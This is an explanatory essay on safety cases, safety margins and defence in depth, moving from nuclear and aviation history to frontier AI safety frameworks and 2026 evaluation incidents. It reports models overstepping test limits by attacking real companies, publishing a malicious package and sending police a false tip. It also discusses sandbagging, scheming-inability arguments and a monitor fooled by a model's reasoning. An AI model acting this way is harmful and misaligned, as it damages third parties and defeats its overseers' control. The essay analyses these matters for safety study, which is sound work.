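Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. They slightly changed the inventors' own examples and often got absurd results. In one example, the argument lists the hazards and claims that the developer has eliminated each of them. The argument depends on the list being complete, yet when confidence in its completeness falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

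Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method would give 89.9% in the first case and 0.009% in the second. They add that nobody would reach the second calculation, because Assurance 2.0 allows numbers only after reviewers have judged every claim true. They give the same answer to another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, in which one claim is very weak and many are strong. If 19 claims have 95% confidence, one has 5%, and all carry equal weight, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is that a reviewer should have rejected the weak claim before anyone calculated an average.

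This is a good answer to the examples, but it relies on reviewers to notice the weak claim. A false claim that everybody believes will pass the logical check and receive a high number. Graydon and Holloway also complained that the inventors of these methods had illustrated them with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Improving the calculations would not provide that validation. To put a meaningful number on the completeness of a hazard list, a developer would need to know how often similar lists had turned out to be incomplete, and AI developers have too short a history to know this.

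Most practitioners seem to share the scepticism. Of 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively, according to Barrett and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle Challenger, where managers trusted low numerical estimates of risk over their engineers' concerns about rubber seals in the cold. Verbal estimates can also be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

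In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argued that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They now give numerical confidence estimates a modest role, such as comparing two versions of an argument or deciding where more evidence would help most. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that making estimates could improve a case even though the estimates themselves were hard to defend. A decision-maker who sees "95%" at the top of a safety case should therefore ask which claims would lower that figure most if they were wrong.

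### Monitoring for hazards nobody can describe

The seven-day claim exists because the developer can't test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of. The template calls for the developer to watch for new attacks after release and withdraw the model if one appears. This is reasonable, but Barrett and colleagues found that it runs into the same problem.

If some doubt remains about whether monitoring would notice a new attack within a day, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from this residual doubt by estimating how likely such an attack is to go unnoticed and how much harm it would do. But the developer introduced monitoring because nobody could describe these attacks. If another system watches the monitoring, the same question arises about that system.

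Barrett and colleagues think this difficulty may be common in safety cases for advanced AI. They tentatively suggest relying more on resilience, and arguing that the people and systems affected could withstand a harmful event whatever its cause. This would end the regress if the developer could limit the harm without knowing the hazard. Evacuating the nearby islands before Castle Bravo would have done this. An equivalent is harder to identify for a model with millions of users, because the developer doesn't control most of the systems that an attack might damage.

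### Cases written to confirm safety

A safety case can satisfy everyone involved and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The pipe had been a danger for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have dealt with it.

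Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated their work as documenting this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the task as finished although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to notice or object. Under Assurance 2.0, a single open hazard would have left the top claim unsupported, but that rule helps only if someone reads the case closely enough to apply it.

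British safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their writers already believe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for advanced AI could do the same. They accept that researchers in this field don't intend to write confirmatory documents and often test rigorously. But they object that developers use the name and prestige of the safety case while leaving out most of the practice behind it.

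In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they scrap the system. They keep a log of hazards and try to eliminate each one. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful, and a named person accepts the remaining risk. Much of the work on AI safety cases considers only whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. They also found errors in how AI safety cases are constructed. The cyberattack template, for example, links evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new types of attack, without an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

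AI developers could adopt much of this practice, such as the hazard log, without understanding their models any better. But it would give them less assurance than it gives an aircraft manufacturer. An engineer knows roughly how thickening a wall will change the stress in it, but developers can't predict the effects of retraining a network nearly as well, as emergent misalignment showed. Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own argument that an AI system will not lead to catastrophe. It covers two example hazards, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, so a complete version would still need the side-claim that there are no others.

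### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind claims in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argues that a model would need two things to cause such harm: situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and the ability to act undetected as well as the most skilled humans can. It reports that, according to tests on simplified tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

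*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is a critique by a team of six led by Stephen Barrett, who also led the 2025 study of confidence. Each member worked about one day a week for three months. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns, so that they would not influence each other. They then checked the logic of every step, independently worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases" against important parts of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved.

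The reviewers found some of the most serious problems before they reached the evidence. They could not find a description of the system the case covers. "The AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the language model together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The case applies to "internal deployment", but it does not specify whether this means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without these details, nobody can properly list the hazards or claim that the list is complete.

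The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the first part of the argument, which DeepMind supports with the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding detection. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. At both companies, an ordinary mistake that nobody was hiding passed through ordinary controls into a system where it could do great damage.

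The CrowdStrike failure is a clear counter-example to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's safety case concerns a model that deliberately pursues its own aims, so we can't infer from them how likely a model without exceptional stealth would be to cause severe harm on purpose. DeepMind could perhaps repair the argument by describing the controls where it uses the model and giving evidence that they would stop a single harmful change.

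The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks them in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. DeepMind had listed several reasons its safety case might fail and stated that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

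The review has limits too. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deploying a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a deployment decision or published it purely as research. DeepMind may also have some of the missing documents but not have released them. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented Assurance 2.0, so it is unsurprising that the team marked the case down for departing from that method. But the questions about the meaning of "model", "internal" and "severe harm" don't depend on any particular method. The reviewers praise DeepMind for stating its argument and possible defeaters unusually explicitly, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Other developers' arguments may have the same gaps but make them harder to find.

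### Stating what the decision-maker understands

A good safety case used to be fairly good evidence that somebody understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is ceasing to be true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent case that no human has thought through. In August 2026 they proposed that the decision-maker should also write a Personal Understanding Statement.

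The statement is a small safety case whose main claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this particular decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering it instead of another. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the conclusion would change if a piece of evidence turned out weaker, raise plausible objections, and say how the case could be revised. Where they rely on someone else's understanding, they have to say so and explain why that trust is justified.

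The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry answers two questions, and the answers determine what to do:

| Does the decision-maker understand it? | Does the decision depend on understanding it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Only its role, such as how a test works inside when only the result matters | No | Record the gap and go on |
| Partly, such as an assumption behind a simplified model | Yes | Learn more, give good reasons for trusting someone who knows, or do not decide |

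Barrett and colleagues tried out the proposal on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts and the decision-maker, with help from a research leader and the method's developer.

The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case, but it did not transfer. The case relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also addressed only severe harm, for which the earlier reviewers had set a threshold of $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The team added its own controls and listed 18 defeaters (reasons the safety argument might fail), many of which remained open. One was that nobody had derived the case's target figure of one in 10,000.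 The team eventually changed the decision from whether to approve the agent to whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and more evidence.

The team also sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about AI far more capable than humans. This case has no specific system to describe and little direct evidence, so the method has to rely much more on theory. The team could still use the method to identify the less justified parts of the argument.

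The researchers did not test whether the statement measures understanding. They designed tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them. They also had no evidence yet that RobotCorp's new controls would work, and the case was too immature to assess its residual doubts. Nobody compared the method with an ordinary safety case, and the people who judged it useful had helped to develop it. The most encouraging result is that writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves.

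In a large company, a chief executive might trust a technical director, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone could show that such a chain of trust is justified. For conventional technology, the chain usually ends with someone who can do the calculation, such as an engineer who knows the stress in the vessel's wall. If the register of an AI decision includes how the network produces its answers, the chain has no such person. The decision-maker can then wait for better science or, as RobotCorp did, choose an option that depends less on that knowledge.

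## Margins, claim limits and layers of protection

Engineers in older industries have also had to go ahead with technologies they only partly understood. They try to limit the damage that gaps in their knowledge can do, and the oldest way is to build everything stronger than the calculations require.

### Safety factors

A safety factor is the load at which engineers expect a structure to fail, divided by the largest load they expect it to carry. A steel vessel whose wall yields at 450 psi and whose relief valve opens at 75 psi has a safety factor of 6. American regulators require only 1.5 for an airliner's structure, where extra weight is expensive.

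In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson list what a safety factor guards against. Loads may be heavier than expected, or the material weaker. Engineers can often measure this variation and put probabilities on it. But the theory of how the structure fails may also be imperfect, the structure may fail in a way nobody knows about, or somebody may have made a mistake. Engineers rarely have a sound basis for putting probabilities on these last three.

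The distinction matters because some engineers would rather calculate the chance of failure from the variation in load and strength, and make the structure just strong enough to meet a target for that chance. Suppose the load and the strength each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of its average.

| Safety factor | Chance of failure from variation alone | Chance of failure if an unknown cause has halved the strength |
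|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 360 |

If the target chance of failure is one in 100,000, a safety factor of 2 meets it without the extra steel needed for a factor of 3. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that some unknown cause has halved the strength, the overall chance of failure is about one in 2,000 with a factor of 2 and about one in 360,000 with a factor of 3. The extra steel helps whatever the cause is. Doorn and Hansson therefore argue that probabilistic design cannot fully replace safety factors.

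A margin protects against an unknown effect only if the effect is smaller than the margin. The Louisville vessel could withstand about three times the pressure at which its relief system opened, but the decomposing sugar pushed the pressure past that limit too.

To add a safety margin, engineers also need to know what to make bigger, and nobody knows of a quantity in a neural network comparable to the thickness of a wall. AI companies' policies do leave a margin between the test result at which they act and the ability they fear. But a test score doesn't measure a load, and no theory relates the size of a gap in scores to the amount of safety it provides.

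### Limits on what anyone may claim

A claim limit is a margin applied to a safety argument instead of a structure. It is the lowest failure probability that a regulator will accept, even if the calculated probability is lower. Suppose a reactor has four identical protection channels, any one of which can shut it down, and each fails on one demand in 100. Multiplying the four probabilities gives one failure in 100 million demands, but few regulators would believe that figure.

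The *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation put the usual limit for a simple system at one failure in 100,000 demands, after accounting for common causes. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. The regulator presents these figures as a judgement about the best that current data and analysis can support.

The Sizewell B power station in Suffolk, which opened in 1995, was the first British reactor whose main protection system relied on software. Its builders aimed for the system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the figure eventually accepted was one in 1,000. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, each imitating a developing emergency, while one in 1,000 takes 3,000. Careful production and independent checks of the code gave the assessors more confidence,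 but they had no agreed way to express that confidence as a number. The system's four channels all ran the same software, so one fault could disable them all.

The station could manage with the lower figure because it had a second protection system for the more frequent kinds of emergency. The second system used magnetic components and no software, so a programming error could not affect it. Claim limits tend to lead to designs like this, because an engineer who needs one failure in a million demands can't reach that by improving a single system and has to add another that works differently.

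A claim limit is also a rough allowance for errors in the safety argument. A regulator that refuses to credit a failure probability below one in 10,000 in effect assumes at least that much chance that something outside the calculation will defeat the system. The limit is crude. A team that makes its system ten times less likely to fail may get no extra credit, and no experiment would show that the right limit is one in 10,000 rather than one in 30,000.

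Bloomfield and Rushby describe a position on AI that amounts to the strictest possible claim limit. In the pure form of this position, the safety case does not rely on the AI components being trustworthy. They note that engineers treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way in critical systems.

### Ranges instead of single figures

When the evidence doesn't support a single number, analysts can report the lowest and highest values that someone could reasonably defend, and see what each implies.

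Take the chemical reactor that overheats 0.05 times a year, with a relief valve that fails on one demand in 100. Suppose that nobody has tested the valve with this sticky product, and that experts would defend any figure from one in 1,000 to one in 10. Then

lowest frequency of bursting = 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 per year, or once in 20,000 years

highest frequency of bursting = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per year, or once in 200 years

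If the plant's limit is one burst in 1,000 years, the middle estimate of one valve failure in 100 demands meets it, since it implies one burst in 2,000 years. But the top of the range exceeds the limit, so the evidence hasn't settled whether the plant meets it. Tests showing that the valve fails no more than once in 50 demands would settle this, because the highest burst frequency would then fall to once in 1,000 years, which just meets the limit.

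Averaging the estimates does not avoid the problem. If the analysts treat one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10 as equally likely, the average is 0.037 (about one in 27). The plant then fails the test that it passed on the middle estimate, so the result still depends on the choice of method.

The ends of a range are also judgements, and they may not account for failure modes that nobody has listed. For a new kind of AI system, a range that reflects the full uncertainty might be so wide that it excludes almost nothing. A decision-maker who always acts on the worst end would then refuse nearly everything, including things that would have saved lives. Still, a wide range is harder to mistake for knowledge than a single figure.

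### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was the first attempt to calculate the whole risk from American nuclear power stations. The team drew event trees, which start from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branch at each protection according to whether it works. The team used fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the branches.

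The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary said that 100 reactors, taken together, were about as likely as meteors to kill 1,000 or more people, with a chance of about one in a million per year. The team thought its probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction.

Common causes were a particular difficulty. Suppose two valves each fail on one demand in 1,000. If they are independent, they fail together once in a million demands. If whatever disables one always disables the other, they fail together once in 1,000. Where the team lacked data, it sometimes took the geometric mean of two such extremes:

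√(0.000001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00003, or about one in 32,000

This estimate differs from each extreme by a factor of about 32. The formula gives a definite number, but it uses no information about the valves except their separate failure rates.

The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group concluded that "the error bounds on those estimates are, in general, greatly understated". It blamed thin data, the study team's inability to quantify common-cause failures, and some questionable statistics. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. But it considered the study a substantial advance on earlier work and wanted the NRC to make more use of the method.

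In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had ranked small leaks and operator error among the main contributors to risk, so it was better at identifying the sources of risk than at estimating the total.

Later experience has not settled the figure either. American power reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. That record gives a 95% confidence interval for the average rate of about one in 160,000 to one in 700 per reactor-year. The study's estimate is well inside that range, but so are figures several times higher.

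The current US guidance, NUREG-1855, separately treats uncertainty about a model's numbers, its form and what it omits. It asks analysts to account for cases where the same uncertainty about the numbers applies to several similar parts. Suppose a type of valve fails either once in 1,000 demands or once in 100, and both rates are equally likely. The average rate is 0.0055, and squaring it would give a chance of about three in 100,000 that two such valves fail together. But both valves have the same true rate, whichever it is. Averaging the squares of the two possible rates accounts for this and gives about five in 100,000, even though the valves fail independently at any given rate.

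Analysts also report any assumption about the model's form that could change the decision. If they knowingly left something out, they can limit the decision to matters the omission cannot affect.

None of this covers unknown omissions, and the NRC does not let a power company remove a protection based on a favourable calculation alone. Under another guide, which applies when a company wants to change its plant, an increase in the frequency of core damage of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The company must still show that the change preserves adequate safety margins and defence in depth.

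### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means providing several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation rules do not allow any single fault in a civil aircraft to cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault seems.

Layers are attractive because their failure rates multiply. If each of two layers fails once in 1,000 demands, and they are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that also disables the other:

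chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help. Making each layer ten times as reliable would lower the probability to about one in 100,000. The engineers could get almost the same improvement just by reducing the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth.

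This is why nuclear engineers work so hard to keep layers of protection separate. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the sealing foam. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, and one reactor lost its emergency core cooling because the cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled all but one of the station's emergency diesel generators.

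Separate cables and buildings do not protect against a mistake that several people share. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. Individual versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were hard, and different people had made related mistakes on them.

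When one AI model checks another, both may well fail on the same cases if they learned from much the same text. Nobody has good figures for the fraction of failures they share. If that fraction could be anything from zero to one, two layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands might together still fail once in 1,000.

### Avoiding faults, tolerating them and recovering

Bloomfield and Rushby place layers of protection within a wider scheme. A fault, such as a programming mistake, can cause an error, meaning that something inside the system is wrong. If nothing corrects the error, it may lead to a failure that affects the outside world. Engineers can intervene at any of these points.

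| Strategy | An example from railways | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid faults | Engineers prove that the signals never send two trains onto one stretch of track | Near-complete understanding of the system |
| Tolerate faults | A separate device stops a train that has passed a red signal | A clear definition of what counts as an error |
| Recover from failure | Investigators change the signalling after a crash | Harm that people can survive and learn from |

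Aircraft makers rely mainly on avoiding faults. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this as the main strategy for AI because testing is not enough for serious risks and nobody has the understanding it requires. They consider proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which rely on world models and proofs, speculative.

They would mostly rely on tolerating faults. Next to a component that nobody can vouch for, the engineers put a "guard", a simpler component that checks its behaviour while it runs and steps in if necessary. They can build the guard without understanding how the other component works. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that protection systems in a nuclear plant monitor limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow, and don't need detailed measurements of the core. If the guard is good enough, the whole system can be very safe even though the engineers assume little about the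 component being guarded.

In 2024 they complained that the company and government AI safety frameworks they had examined barely addressed such designs. They compared most frameworks' reliance on adjusting the model itself, for example by fine-tuning, to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

However, many guards need AI too. A device that stops a car from hitting a cyclist has to recognise the cyclist, and engineers have no conventional program that does this reliably. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting more complicated guards inside simpler ones, until the outermost is simple enough for engineers to check fully. They would also limit each AI component to narrow conditions. This plan is plausible for a vehicle, which can usually stop, but less plausible for a general-purpose chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers will also need to improve the models, and they disagree with others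 mainly about how much credit to give for those improvements.

Recovery suits new technologies whose failures are tolerable, because people can learn from those failures, but it does not suit irreversible harm such as millions of deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby would still use the methods of recovery to detect near misses, so that people can act before a catastrophe. This works if milder events precede the catastrophe and people notice them.

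### The 2026 testing incidents

Cybersecurity evaluations of AI models are a good test case for these ideas. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, developers often switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from doing so. They rely on containment in a network sealed off from the internet to keep the attacks harmless.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its Claude models could reach the internet without breaking out. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic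 and Irregular, the company that provided the tests, had left the connection open.

The search found three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth from January, which was in a set of records that the first search had missed.

| Model | What happened | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
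| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software repository | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It attacked an unrelated company after failing to reach its target | It broke in, but stopped after concluding that the company was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task and attacked outside systems | It gained access to third parties' systems |

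The tests nominally had several layers of protection, but most of them depended on the staff's false belief that the network was sealed, so they failed from a common cause. Because of this belief, the staff ran the models without the usual safeguards, told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, and did not check the connections or watch the runs closely enough to discover the mistake. The models still had their safety training, but the false instructions undermined that layer too.

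In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' conduct matches what their developers intend. In September it withdrew much of that defence. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that its surroundings were real, its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when researchers repeated the run.

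Anthropic then simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models correctly described the test as a simulation.

A separate case gives some idea of how the models behave without a false claim of isolation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. If a model's own restraint fails about once in five runs, it reduces the danger by a factor of five, which is useful but far too little for a main layer of protection.

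Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The safeguards that ship with its released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated, and the monitor relied on that description. A safeguard that depends on a system's own account of its surroundings can repeat that system's mistakes. The successful monitors had an advantage because the company evaluated them on attacks it already knew about.

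Recovery depended on somebody noticing the intrusions, which took months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected them on their own. The company later extended its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate, which matters because nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the company responsible.

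Milder incidents took just as long to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic considers the harm minimal. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out tasks on random web pages on July 18 when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. People can still correct a false tip after 81 days, but if the harm had been irreversible,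 finding out sooner would hardly have helped.

Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four cybersecurity incidents, and it is probably right. Its staff could have found the open connection by testing every route to the internet before they started, which requires no understanding of how a neural network works. The same check would not have helped OpenAI, because its models found a way through a barrier that was in place.

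## How AI developers decide when a danger cannot be ruled out

Isolation can protect outsiders while a developer tests a model, but after release anyone can use it, including people who want help making a weapon. The leading AI companies have therefore published safety frameworks that describe how they decide which protections a model needs.

In most of these frameworks, the company describes an ability that would be dangerous, called a capability threshold, and tests whether the model is well below it. If the company can't show this, it adds stronger safeguards or holds the model back until those safeguards are ready.

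Biological weapons have led to some of the hardest decisions. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a stricter set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a model also needed these protections if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so doubt counted against the model, as it does in a safety case.

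### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes between "rule-out" and "rule-in" tests. The company concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it does badly on a rule-out test, and that it has the ability if it does well on a rule-in test. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually involve trials with people and are harder to run.

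A model that completes a task can certainly do it. A model that fails has shown only that these testers, with these methods, did not elicit the ability, meaning get the model to use it. Someone else might succeed just by trying more often. If a model succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail a single test, but it has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic saw a similar effect on a set of difficult biology questions, where Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when graders counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. The company relied on the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That is reasonable for biology, but an attacker who asks for a computer program can often run each version to see which works.

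OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* describes test results as a lower bound for this reason, and adds that further training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more ability. Ordinary mishaps can also lower a score. On one virology task, the versions of Anthropic's models without safeguards, which are supposed to show the full danger, did worse than the final versions. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of researching at length. On those questions, it scored lower than an older model. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose.

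A test of an AI model shows only the minimum the model can do. Developers try to compensate by giving the model tools, removing its tendency to refuse, and taking precautions at a score lower than the one they consider dangerous. These steps make developers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but don't establish the most the model can do.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial to measure its "uplift", or how much more people could do with the model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies with a trial of this kind.

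The plans averaged 25% in the control group and 63% in the Opus 4 group. The table compares these and other results with the limits Anthropic used.

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the control group's score | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk |
| First virology task | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules the ability out; above 0.8 rules it in |
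| Second virology task | 0.72 | Same as for the first task |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Concern begins at 27 of 33 |

On the planning trial alone, the model was within the acceptable range. But each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Both averages are unlikely to have been off by that much in opposite directions, but the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable result from an alarming one.

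The other evidence was mixed too. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic did not know how well a written plan predicts real-world success, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and released the model with them. These protections include classifiers, programs that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take a thief a long time. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if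 later tests showed Opus 4 did not need them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70, kept the ordinary protections.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the new safeguards' classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed it earlier. A developer that adds a safeguard because it is unsure about a model also has to check that the safeguard is running.

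### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. Under its framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the agent as High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met this threshold.

The tests had not shown a sudden jump in ability. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of the models beat the human average of 40%. On questions about laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert. Its advantage was clearer on questions that required a lot of searching. It answered four of ten very hard questions correctly, while the older o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could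 greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set such people back by months.

Because the agent had web access, it might have scored well by finding answers online instead of working them out, so the tests could overstate its reasoning ability as well as understate it.

OpenAI was cautious mainly because its previous models were already close to the threshold. Several improvements that might each look minor could together put a model over it. This is a good argument against comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor, because a company might then never find a step large enough to act on.

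The decision led OpenAI to check all of the agent's traffic. A fast program detects anything related to biology and passes it to a slower AI model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. The company also bans accounts that seek help with biological threats. OpenAI later gave a version of *GPT-5* the same High classification.

### A trial with 153 novices

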